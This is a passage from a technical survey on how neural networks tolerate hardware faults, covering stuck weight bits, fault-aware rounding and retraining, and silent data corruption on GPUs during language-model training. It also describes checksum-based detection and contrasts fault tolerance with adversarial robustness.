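In the earlier 8-bit example, a top bit stuck at 1 turned a weight of 0.03, stored as +3, into −1.25. A location with this fault can hold only the whole numbers from −128 to −1. The closest of these to +3 is −1, so the program stores −1 and the weight becomes −0.01. This reduces the error from 1.28 to 0.04. The method can do little for a large positive weight such as +100, where the best available value is still −1, but most trained weights are small.

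The program builds a table of replacement numbers in advance. Each of the eight bits can be working, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 fault patterns. For each pattern, the table lists the best replacement for each of the 256 possible numbers. Building the table took 1.3 seconds, and adapting a network to a chip took less than three seconds.

Hanif and Shafique tested this on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 1% of the memory bits stuck, accuracy fell by 0.65 percentage points, compared with 15.8 when the faults were ignored. With 4% stuck, it fell by 3.15 points instead of 79.5. At that rate, about 28% of the weights contain at least one faulty bit, so a network can stay accurate with many damaged weights if each is only slightly wrong.

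Fault-aware rounding also makes retraining more effective. With 4% of the bits stuck, rounding alone gave 90.23% accuracy, about the same as the 90.13% from five epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining without it. With 20% stuck, five epochs of retraining reached 42% without fault-aware rounding and 90.4% with it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 10% of the bits stuck, retraining alone recovered only 4.36 points of accuracy, while combining it with fault-aware rounding recovered 66.97. Retraining alone probably recovers so little because a training step changes a weight only slightly, which seldom removes the large jump that a stuck high bit causes.

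Fine-tuning on the actual fault leaves the faulty value in place and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate, whereas the two previous methods replace that value with a better one. Ait Alama and colleagues add an operation to the simulated network that sets the faulty bit to its stuck value in every number that passes through the broken part. They then continue training for a few epochs on a sample of 1,000 to 20,000 examples, depending on the network.

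They fine-tuned networks with stuck high-order fraction bits, which do moderate damage. In one of their worst cases, a small image network lost about seven points of accuracy when such a bit stuck in a link between two processing elements. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 56.2–57.4% to 63.0–63.4%, close to the original 63.9%. In some other cases, the fine-tuned network did better than the original. AlexNet in bfloat16, for example, scored 57.2% without the fault and at least 58% with the fault after fine-tuning. Some of the recovery must therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from adaptation to the fault.

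Ait Alama and colleagues object that pruning assumes a zero during training where the real chip produces something else. This is true of a chip without a bypass, but Zhang and colleagues' bypass makes the faulty element contribute zero, as training assumes. Ait Alama and colleagues' better argument is that fine-tuning needs no extra circuits and keeps a slightly faulty element in use. The bypass is still safer for an element that produces huge errors.

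### The cost of treating every chip separately

Each faulty chip needs its own retraining because each has its own fault map. For AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues took about an hour per chip to retrain for 25 epochs. With a quarter of the elements faulty, five epochs took 12 minutes and gave almost the same accuracy as 25.

Retraining the network for each faulty chip may be acceptable for a few satellites but not for a production line. *eFAT* reports that one epoch on a single graphics card takes 13.9 seconds for a modest network on CIFAR-10 and about 150 minutes for the larger VGG16 on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. Running one epoch of VGG16 for each of 1,000 faulty chips would therefore take about 104 days on that card.

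Chips with few faults need less retraining, so a fixed number of epochs is too many for some chips and too few for others. *Reduce* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) first measures how many epochs a network needs to reach a required accuracy at several fault rates, then looks up the number for each chip's fault rate. The number varied between random fault maps with the same fault rate, so using the average left some networks below the required accuracy. The paper recommends using the highest number from five trial runs.

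*eFAT* can also retrain one network for use on two chips. It merges their fault maps, marking an element as faulty if it is faulty on either chip. If 10% of the elements are faulty on each chip and the faults are independent, 10% + 10% − 1% = 19% are faulty in the merged map. The amount of retraining usually rises steeply with the fault rate, so one run at 19% can easily require more than two runs at 10%. Merging helps only when the two maps overlap more than chance would predict, so the program searches for such pairs and merges them only if it estimates that this will reduce retraining.

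In a simulation of 100 chips with an average of 10% faulty elements, this approach met the accuracy target on more chips than a fixed schedule did, with less retraining. Pairing chips at random gave worse results than retraining for each one separately. Because the simulated faults were random and independent, there was little overlap for the search to find. Real chips from one factory might have faults in similar places, in which case merging could save more retraining.

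Merging works only for a limited number of chips. If 10% of the elements on each of 100 chips were faulty, independently of the other chips, fewer than two of the 65,536 elements would work on all 100. A network that has to run on any chip therefore cannot avoid every possible fault.

### One network for many chips

Without fault maps, the program can aim for a low average loss over the faults a chip might have:

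minimise over W: E_faults E_data [ loss( f(x; M * W + (1 − M) * S), t ) ]

Here f is the network's output for the input x, t is the correct answer, and E is the average over random fault maps and the training data. The program can't compute the average over all fault maps, so it draws a new random map at each training step. Over many steps, the updates approximate the average.

The two-input unit illustrates this compromise. Suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and each weight independently has a 30% chance of being stuck at zero. The average error is then smallest when both weights are set to 0.69. The table compares these weights with the original weights and with weights fitted to a chip whose first weight is stuck.

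| Chip | Original weights (0.6 and 0.6) | Trained on random faults (0.69 and 0.69) | Fitted to the first fault (0.6 and 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0 | 0.031 | 0.230 |
| First weight stuck | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.130 |
| Second weight stuck | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.360 |

The fitted weights work by far the best on the chip they were made for, but they do badly on a chip with no faults and don't help if the other weight sticks instead. Training on random faults helps less, but it helps whichever weight sticks, and it makes the network only slightly worse on a chip with no faults.

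For this unit, the average squared error is the ordinary error with both weights multiplied by 1 − p, plus a penalty of p(1 − p)(w₁² + w₂²), where p is the chance of a fault. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it favours several moderate weights over a few large ones. Ordinary regularization, which discourages large weights to prevent overfitting, has a similar effect without simulating faults.

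*Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019) compares a regularized network with an overfitted one of the same design. The regularized network's weights had about a tenth of the spread. With half the weights in the fully connected layers set to zero, it kept 84.78% accuracy, while the overfitted network dropped to 54.49%. Because the overfitted network was deliberately poor, the comparison probably overstates how much regularization would help a well-trained network.

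#### Random weight dropping

Xiang and colleagues train networks to tolerate faults using drop-connect, which other researchers had invented to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the program sets a random share of the weights to zero and does not update them. It also scales up the layer's output to compensate. The trained network needs no fault map or on-chip retraining, and it can tolerate new faults that appear as the devices age.

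The experiments used three image networks on CIFAR-10, with 100 simulated crossbars at each fault rate. With 10% of the weights reading as zero, two of the networks, VGG13 and MobileNetV2, lost less than 2% accuracy. Losses were larger at higher fault rates, generally 4–10% with 20% of the weights stuck and 6–20% with 30% stuck.

The best results came from dropping more weights in training than would be faulty on the chip, but dropping more than 30–40% reduced accuracy even on sound hardware. Because the drop rate in training differs from the chip's fault rate, the stored averages that the network's normalization layers use to rescale numbers must also be corrected. Xiang and colleagues update these averages by running the training data through the network once more at the expected fault rate, with the weights frozen.

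They kept layers with 1 × 1 convolution filters off the faulty devices. These filters have only one weight for each pair of input and output channels, so a fault removes the whole connection. Drop-connect didn't work well on these layers, and accuracy was much lower when they also ran on faulty crossbars. The reported fault rates therefore don't apply to the whole network. In ResNet-20, enlarging some of these filters to 3 × 3 let them run on the crossbar with similar accuracy.

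Adding channels gives a network more working weights to compensate for the stuck ones. A widened ResNet-20 lost only 0.2% accuracy with 10% of its weights stuck and 3% with 20% stuck. But adding 60% more channels took about 2.5 times the running time and energy. VGG13 hardly improved beyond a 40% increase in channels.

#### Random stuck devices

Drop-connect prepares a network only for weights that read as zero. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* uses a more realistic set of faults. For every batch of training examples, the program picks devices at random and replaces their conductances with high or low values based on measurements of real stuck devices. It then switches off the gradient for the affected weights during that step.

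The researchers tested the method on a toy problem, in which a network with eight hidden units separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, and simulated 10,000 transfers of the network to a chip. After this training, the network classified 79.5% of the test points correctly in at least 95% of the transfers, compared with 18.5% after ordinary training. With a threshold of 90% of transfers, the figures are 87.5% and 71%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the threshold. The simulation also included imprecise programming and disturbance from neighbouring devices, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from tolerating stuck devices.

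Switching off the gradient seems to matter less when the faults are random. *FTT-NAS* compared training with and without it and found no difference in the result. A weight that is stuck in one training step usually works in the next, so updating its stored value isn't wasted the way it would be for a permanently stuck weight.

#### Searching for a better design

*FTT-NAS* also looks for network designs that tolerate faults well. A controller, which is a small neural network, proposes how to connect the layers and which operations to use, from roughly 10²⁵ possible combinations. Training each proposal from scratch would take far too long, so all of them share one large set of weights. The program tests each proposal with and without random faults, then uses a weighted average of the two accuracies to train the controller to propose higher-scoring kinds of design more often. Meanwhile, it trains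 the shared weights on a similar mixture of runs with and without faults.

The weight faults imitate those in memristors. Most stuck weights are stuck at zero, and about one in six is stuck at the positive or negative end of the range. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | No faults | 4% of weights stuck | 8% stuck | 12% stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.7% | 64.8% | 17.8% | 11.0% |
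| ResNet-18, trained with 8% stuck | 92.0% | 86.4% | 60.8% | 25.6% |
| Small searched network, trained with 8% stuck | 90.8% | 86.2% | 69.6% | 38.4% |
| Larger searched network, trained with 8% stuck | 92.1% | 88.8% | 79.3% | 54.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training with faults, not from the search. A searched network without fault training scored 19.6% with 8% of its weights stuck, barely more than ResNet-18. In a separate test, the best of five randomly chosen designs reached 64.0% after training with faults, against 68.5% for the searched design. The larger searched network does much better and has slightly fewer weights than ResNet-18, but needs more than three times as many calculations.

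Under these faults, the search tended to select ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions. The researchers suggest this is because these layers have smaller weights, so a weight stuck at the end of the range is closer to its correct value. For errors in the calculations, the search tended to select operations with fewer multiplications, because each multiplication can introduce an error. A design that tolerates one kind of fault well may therefore be a poor choice for another.

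ResNet-18 seems to tolerate more faults when a fault map is available. Hanif and Shafique kept 90.23% accuracy with known faults in 4% of the bits, which affects more than a quarter of the weights. Training on random faults gave 86.4% accuracy with unknown faults in only 4% of the weights. The comparison is rough because the stuck values differ between the two studies. A manufacturer could combine the two methods by training one network on random faults and then using fault-aware rounding to adapt it to each chip in a few seconds.

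### Learning while the faults are present

Some chips train the network themselves, so the stuck weights are there from the first step. A memristor chip updates the weights by sending programming pulses to the devices, and the next forward pass reflects how the devices actually changed. In 2018, Can Li and colleagues trained a multilayer network this way on a physical array of hafnium-oxide memristors and found that training let the network adapt to the array's imperfections.

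*State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics* (November 2026) uses a simulated network with two layers of weights to compare faults present during training with the same faults added afterwards. The first layer has 802,816 weights and learns by a local rule that strengthens a connection when an input pulse comes shortly before the unit's own pulse and weakens it when the order is reversed. The second layer learns from its errors in the usual way.

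Accuracy was much higher when the faults were present during training, but training didn't fully compensate for them. With 10% of the first layer's weights stuck at the highest conductance, the network reached 89.93% accuracy, compared with about 95% without faults in a separate experiment.

The local rule doesn't use the network's errors, so it can't train the first layer to correct specifically for a stuck weight. Much of the adaptation probably happens in the second layer, which learns to classify whatever pulses the damaged first layer sends. At the end of each epoch, the program rescales the device states feeding each unit towards a fixed total. If some are stuck high, rescaling lowers the others, which may offset part of the error.

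In a May 2026 study, Fang and Wang examined which hardware flaws training can compensate for. They simulated an analog chip with several flaws at once, and an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 scored only 35.77% on CIFAR-10 when run on it. They then varied one flaw at a time and trained the network with the flaws present in the forward pass.

Training brought accuracy back to near its ideal level despite random noise and variation between devices. In these cases, every weight still responds to its updates, even if imprecisely. Training failed when the currents in the crossbar strongly affected each other, because the gradients became erratic. It also failed when the chip rounded its results and the program did not account for this. Rounding turns a smooth slope into flat steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training works again if the program computes gradients as though there were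 no rounding.

Stuck weights came in between. At moderate fault rates the gradients stayed stable and training recovered the lost accuracy, but only if the remaining weights had enough redundancy. Fang and Wang don't quantify how much is enough, and they tested only one network on one set of images. Their finding agrees with the two-input example, where the factor 1 − r² measures how much of the lost input has no substitute.

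### False convergence

A loss that falls to zero doesn't prove that training has worked around a fault. Triplet networks, which learn to judge whether two things (such as photographs of faces) belong to the same class, can reach a perfect loss without learning anything. Training runs three inputs through three copies of the same network. The anchor and the positive example belong to the same class, and the negative example belongs to a different one. Each copy outputs a short list of numbers, and the loss is

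loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

where d is the squared distance between two outputs. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin m.

Suppose the output consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, m is 1, and a fault in the hardware that processes the negative examples holds the first number at 0. The network can then learn to output (1, 0) for every image. The anchor and the positive coincide, but the fault changes the negative's output to (0, 0), a squared distance of 1 away. The loss is therefore zero even though the network can't tell any two images apart, a failure called false convergence.

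One remedy for a number stuck at 0 is to add a small penalty on the squared size of the anchor's output. The false solution always incurs the full penalty for an output of size 1. With two classes, a solution that separates them can output (0, 0.5) for one and (0, −0.5) for the other. The squared distance between these outputs is also 1, but the penalty is only a quarter as large, so training now favours this solution.

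The penalty doesn't help if the number is stuck at 1 or −1. A network that outputs (0, 0) for every image incurs no penalty, and the stuck number already puts the negative at a squared distance of 1. The remedy in this case is a larger margin. The stuck number can contribute at most 2² = 4 to the squared distance, so with a margin of 5 the false solution always leaves some loss. To remove that loss, the network has to use its second number to separate the classes, which can contribute up to 4 more. Neither remedy repairs the fault, but both stop the network from using it instead of learning to separate the classes.

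## Training language models on defective processors

In simulations, most language models trained with one defective GPU performed as well as those trained on fault-free hardware. The other runs crashed or produced a worse model, sometimes with no sign of trouble during training. In field data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only three of 18 incidents of silent data corruption caused a visible training failure.

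### How an arithmetic error reaches the weights

Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory, so a lasting defect is usually in the circuits that calculate rather than in a stored weight. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of eight defective machines at ByteDance, and seven were in calculation. The eighth was a memory fault that the error correction failed to report, which flipped one bit of a number between the forward and the backward pass.

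Each layer does three large multiplications per training step, so a faulty arithmetic circuit can affect the weights in three ways. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 0.5 and receives an input of 2.

- The forward pass computes the output, 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the circuit returns 4 instead, every later layer works with a wrong number, and so does the loss.
- The backward pass computes how the loss depends on the input, so that earlier layers can adjust. If the gradient arriving from the next layer is 0.1, the right value is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An error here misleads all the earlier layers.
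- The backward pass also computes the gradient of the weight itself, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight should move from 0.5 to 0.48. If the circuit returns 0.8, the weight moves to 0.42.

In all three cases healthy memory ends up holding a wrong weight, and the defective circuit may corrupt the next update too.

### Simulated defects in 7,664 training runs

*LLM-PRISM* (April 2026) is the largest experiment on this problem. Simulating a whole training run at the circuit level would take too long, so Tyagi and colleagues worked in two stages. They first injected stuck-at faults into the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, with more faults in larger units, and ran calculations recorded from real training through the faulty circuits. This produced more than 6,000 error patterns.

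The error patterns were often much more structured than a random bit flip. A stuck bit in a matrix-multiplication unit corrupted small 3 × 3 patches of the result, always at the same bit position. A stuck output bit in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a huge outlier. A fault in a cache, the small fast memory next to the circuits, corrupted a whole row of a matrix. Tung and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, spent three million simulator-hours on a data-centre GPU design and also found errors that affect several bits and neighbouring results at once.

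In the second stage, the researchers replayed the patterns in software during real training, leaving out any that the chip's protection would have caught. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 H100s, one of which simulated a defect from a chosen step onwards. The error rate r was the probability that the defect corrupted a given training step. A rate of 1 represents a hard stuck-at fault, which corrupts every step, and lower rates represent defects that appear only under some conditions.

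The runs that went wrong did so in different ways. Many involved NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity. When the loss is NaN, the training software skips that step and halves a scaling factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. Tyagi and colleagues describe four patterns:

- **Spike and recover.** The loss jumps now and then, the software skips the bad steps, and the loss returns to normal.
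- **Spike and degrade.** NaNs come so often that the scaling factor collapses. The software skips many steps, and the loss rises.
- **Silent degradation.** No NaN appears, but the loss settles above its normal level.
- **Gradual drift.** The loss looks normal while the weights move steadily away from those of the fault-free run.

Experiments that inject a single error can reveal only the first pattern, which may be why training has a reputation for tolerating hardware errors.

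Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. Fault-free runs also differ by up to 1%, so a smaller change is little evidence that the faults had an effect. The percentages depend on which error rates the researchers chose to test, so they don't measure how likely a real defect is to be harmless.

The researchers gave some of the larger models two language tests, one on filling gaps in children's books and one on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from the "spike and recover" and "gradual drift" groups scored measurably lower than fault-free models on both tests, even though their perplexity was nearly normal.

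### Why FP8 looks both safest and most fragile

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, as the most resilient of the three formats they tested, followed by bfloat16 and float16, but FP8 runs crashed most often. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes the crashed runs.

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed by over 1% | Crashed | Changed, as a share of finished runs |
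|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 8.6% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 0.9% |

The ranking is based on the spread of final perplexities, so it excludes runs that crashed. FP8 does well because nearly every FP8 run that a fault harmed crashed before the end. FP8 runs with a defective GPU are the least likely to finish, but an FP8 run that does finish is very likely to be sound.

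The better format depends on which kind of failure does more harm. When a run crashes, engineers lose the work since the last saved copy of the model, but they know something is wrong. If the model degrades silently, they may release a worse model without knowing it. Some float16 runs finished with perplexity about 600% above normal.

The researchers attribute the crashes to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, which makes numbers overflow sooner. This can't be right for bfloat16, because its range is far wider than float16's and training with it still crashed more often. The wide range may even be the cause. Flipping the top exponent bit in bfloat16 turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸, as in the earlier float32 example, and the next multiplication can easily overflow.

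### Rate, timing and place

When errors occurred in at most one training step in 100, Tyagi and colleagues couldn't distinguish the final perplexities from the fault-free ones. Damage appeared at five steps in 100 and above. Even with an error at every step, the median float16 run finished with a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found a similar threshold by a different method. They trained models with Meta's Llama architecture on one GPU and flipped bits in the inputs of its matrix-multiplication instructions. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. A model with 60 million weights normally reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. The loss was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in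 one in ten steps, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000. Training seems to repair the damage if it has enough clean steps between faults.

In *LLM-PRISM*, faults that began early were worse, with final perplexities varying more when the fault started at step 2,571 than at step 5,142 or 7,713. The researchers attribute this to the model being less stable early in training, but a fault that starts earlier also corrupts more steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. An error's initial size is a poor predictor of its final effect. Xia and colleagues point out that some large errors fade, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage.

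Where an error occurred mattered more than whether the software checked for NaN. At comparable rates, errors in forward outputs and input gradients crashed about 60% of the runs, while errors in weight gradients had little effect. One reason is that the GPUs work on different examples and average their weight gradients before each update. If one of 16 GPUs computes a gradient that is too high by 8, the average is too high by only 0.5. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, also smooths the gradients over several steps.

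Averaging can't fully explain this, because the GPUs also average the gradients computed from a corrupted forward output. A forward error probably does more harm because it distorts the gradients of many weights at once.

Averaging also has the drawback that one corrupted gradient enters the update that every GPU applies, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Averaging cannot dilute an infinite value, which remains infinite whether it is divided by 16 or 16,000.

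Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can let one corrupted gradient entry suppress all the others. It limits the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, to a threshold τ by multiplying every entry by τ/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ exceeds τ. With a threshold of 1 and a normal size of 2, this factor is 0.5. If one corrupted entry raises the size to 10,000, the factor falls to 0.0001, and the healthy entries shrink to 1/5,000 of their usual value. If the size is infinite, the factor is zero, so the optimizer gets no information from that batch and continues in the direction of earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this on their single GPU and expect it to be worse in a large cluster, where one faulty chip could waste a step for thousands of others.

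Without gradient clipping, one enormous gradient can stop a weight from changing. The usual optimizers divide each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and an enormous gradient can make that average infinite. In one reported run, training stalled completely.

The two studies reached different conclusions about errors in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these errors caused brief disturbances but almost never raised the final loss, while errors in the backward pass often did. Their errors were also much less extensive, corrupting the work of one narrow part of the GPU, whereas the patterns in *LLM-PRISM* could corrupt a whole row of a matrix. This may explain the different results, though neither study tested it.

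All these models are tiny by current standards. Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 405 billion weights, over 1,000 times as many as the larger GPT-2 model. The experiments show how a defect can damage training and which errors matter most. Their thresholds and crash rates may not hold for a model that trains for months on thousands of GPUs, because averaging dilutes moderate errors far more at that scale and a single infinite value affects far more machines.

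### Training on real defective machines

Simulated defects may differ from real ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed Amazon's cloud tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, with every operation in a fixed order. Two healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

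Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values output by one type of layer were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100, but the overall effect on the gradients was slight. In the worst single step on any machine, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

Over a longer run, the loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, while the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The simulations had shown the same "gradual drift". The weights drifted at about the same rate on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only cause a small initial difference in the weights, which the training process then increases.

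A model that takes a different path in training doesn't necessarily end up worse. The team also fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on multiple-choice questions. On one question set, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine reached 90.79% accuracy, and most of those trained on defective machines came within a percentage point of that. The models from defective machines typically gave different answers from the healthy one on about 5% of questions, but a model trained on healthy hardware with the examples in a different order differed on 6.7%. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop in test scores in *LLM-PRISM* is due to the faults.

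One defective machine produced a model that got every CosmosQA question wrong, after its loss jumped near the end of training. On two other machines, the loss jumped in the middle of training, so the models had time to recover and reached normal accuracy. The first machine produced good models on the other two question sets reported alongside CosmosQA, so testing it on one task would have been little help in predicting its results on another.

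### Faulty GPUs at ByteDance

Two studies from July 2026 cover large commercial training runs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

Some of these failures looked like software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept a word's number within the model's vocabulary. The program then looked up a word that didn't exist and crashed at a correct line of code. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in six of those runs, at different steps. A programming error would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

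Standard tests missed most of the defective GPUs. The manufacturer's diagnostic tools detected 30% of them, a popular stress test detected 20%, and a method that searches for inputs especially likely to reveal defects detected 37.5%. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts were normal.

Only a quarter of the defects were found before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter were found within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the later defects to wear, and the manufacturer's analysis supports them, pointing to electrical resistance that shifts under heavy use. Error rates also tended to rise once a GPU had started to fail. But the tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, so some defects found late may have been present earlier.

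The second study covers 35 million GPU-hours of training, monitored by a system that Lei and colleagues built. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google estimated a similar frequency, one every week or two, for training its Gemini models on different chips. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, after operators had removed the faulty GPUs found by then.

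Every incident recurred on the GPU where it first occurred, sometimes within seconds, sometimes after days. One GPU passed all its tests after a restart, then failed again a month later with the same memory fault. The monitoring would also have flagged a single error from a cosmic ray, but it flagged none, which is good evidence that lasting defects cause most silent errors in this kind of training.

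Both studies rely on evidence from one company, ByteDance, and they are not independent. ByteDance had already removed the GPUs that failed its initial stress tests, so the counts leave out the faults that were easiest to detect. Other chips, cooling systems and workloads could give different rates. The studies also can't show how much a silent error harms a finished commercial model, because the operators removed faulty GPUs when they found them.

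### How a permanent defect can show only rarely

A stuck bit causes an error only when the program uses that circuit and the correct value is the opposite of the stuck one. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four of their GPUs in six number formats. One GPU failed only in 32-bit floating point. None failed in float16 or bfloat16, so testing only those formats would have found no errors. In another set of GPUs, one gave wrong results only for inputs within certain ranges.

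Some defects also depend on the state of the chip. Suppose a worn adder is slightly too slow, and the delay matters only when a carry has to travel through 12 binary digits in a row. With random digits, such a carry occurs in about one sum in 4,096. If the chip is hot enough for the delay to matter only 1% of the time, this permanent flaw makes about one sum in 400,000 wrong.

Lei and colleagues saw this on a real GPU. They ran the same small training program 50 times, and the loss went wrong in one run. They then repeated a single faulty multiplication 920,000 times and measured an error rate of about two in a billion. A simple stuck-at fault would give the same wrong answer every time the same circuit received the same numbers. Because the results varied, either the defect depended on conditions such as heat or voltage, or the work ran on different circuits each time. Across the defective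 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed, the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% to one in 100 million.

Finding the rarest defects by rerunning the job therefore takes a great deal of computing. For a defect that disturbs the loss in one step out of 10,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that this search would take nearly three times as much computing as the entire training run.

### Catching errors during training

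Checksums are a cheaper way to catch errors than doing every calculation twice. To check the matrix product C = AB, the software adds up each row of C. It also adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those totals. In exact arithmetic, the two results must match:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93 again. If a faulty circuit returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97, and the mismatch shows which row is wrong.

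Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes roughly 3n² operations. For n = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic, though moving the data adds further overhead.

Rounding makes the method harder to use. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, so the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, and this difference can hide a real error. Lei and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the results inside the chip while they are still in 32-bit form. In tests with small injected errors, this version caught 98%, while checksums of the rounded results caught none. Those checksums caught every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

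Checksums cover only the calculations that have such a rule. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their defective machines, only one machine triggered frequent alarms. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the other faults were outside the matrix-multiplication circuits.

ByteDance's system therefore also uses calculations that training repeats anyway. To save memory, training software often discards a layer's outputs after the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. Lei and colleagues reduce the original and recomputed outputs to short fingerprints, which must match on fault-free hardware. Comparing these fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for others. With all checks on, training slowed by 1.6% to 2.4%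 on average. In production, the system ran only a sample of the checksums, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

Periodic repeats of whole training tasks and a review of failed jobs revealed one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that the system didn't cover. Comparing two runs on the same GPU misses an error if a circuit makes the same mistake both times, because the results agree. This may partly explain the finding that all incidents were irregular, although the initial stress tests should remove many GPUs with constant errors.

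The same problem affects the remedy that Altenbernd and colleagues propose. Their software checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and recomputes the step when it finds one. This added about 1% to the training time and restored the loss to its fault-free level in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. However, they switched the faults off during the recomputation, and a permanently stuck bit could corrupt the second attempt in the same way.

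Comparing different GPUs avoids this. When Zheng and colleagues suspect a hardware fault, they split the cluster into two halves, give both the same data and compare fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. This slows the replayed steps by less than 4% and usually identifies the faulty group of GPUs within 100 steps. The job can then resume within an hour without that group, while engineers look for the defective GPU. Taking fingerprints after every operation would show exactly where an error began, but it makes training take almost eight times as long. It can also hide the fault, because heavy monitoring changed the timing on two of the defective GPUs enough to lower their error rate.

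## How fault tolerance differs from adversarial robustness

A network can tolerate thousands of stuck weights and still fail on a slightly altered input, and the reverse is also possible. Fault tolerance depends on the average effect of random damage to the weights, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst possible small change to each input. The two are related because a fault in the first layer sometimes has exactly the same effect as a change to the input, but that change can be far too large for an adversarial defence to cover.

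### The two objectives

Training on random faults aims for a low value of

E_faults E_data [ loss( f(x; W′), t ) ], where W′ = M * W + (1 − M) * S

As before, M marks the sound weights, S holds the stuck values and t is the correct answer. The input x is unaltered. Adversarial training, as Duddu and colleagues and Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, define it, aims for a low value of

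E_data [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x + δ; W), t ) ]

Here the weights have no faults, δ is the change to the input, and ‖δ‖ is its size. This is usually the largest change to any single pixel, but it can also be the length of δ as a vector.

Both properties also have strict definitions. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier as robust at an input if every other input within a given distance gets the same answer. Duddu and colleagues' strict definition of fault tolerance similarly limits how far a fault may move any output. Both definitions measure change from the network's undisturbed behaviour, so a network that labels every image "cat" counts as adversarially robust at any distance. The two training objectives avoid this problem because they use the correct answer.

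### What changes, and who chooses the change

An adversarial input enters the network the same way as ordinary data, whereas a hardware fault can occur anywhere inside it, so Fasfous and colleagues treat the two as different threats. Location matters even when both disturbances are random. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, a network trained with errors in 1% of its weight bits misclassified 6.4% of test images when such errors were present. When 0.5% of the bits in the images were wrong instead, it misclassified 22.4%. Training with input errors as well reduced that figure to 9.1%.

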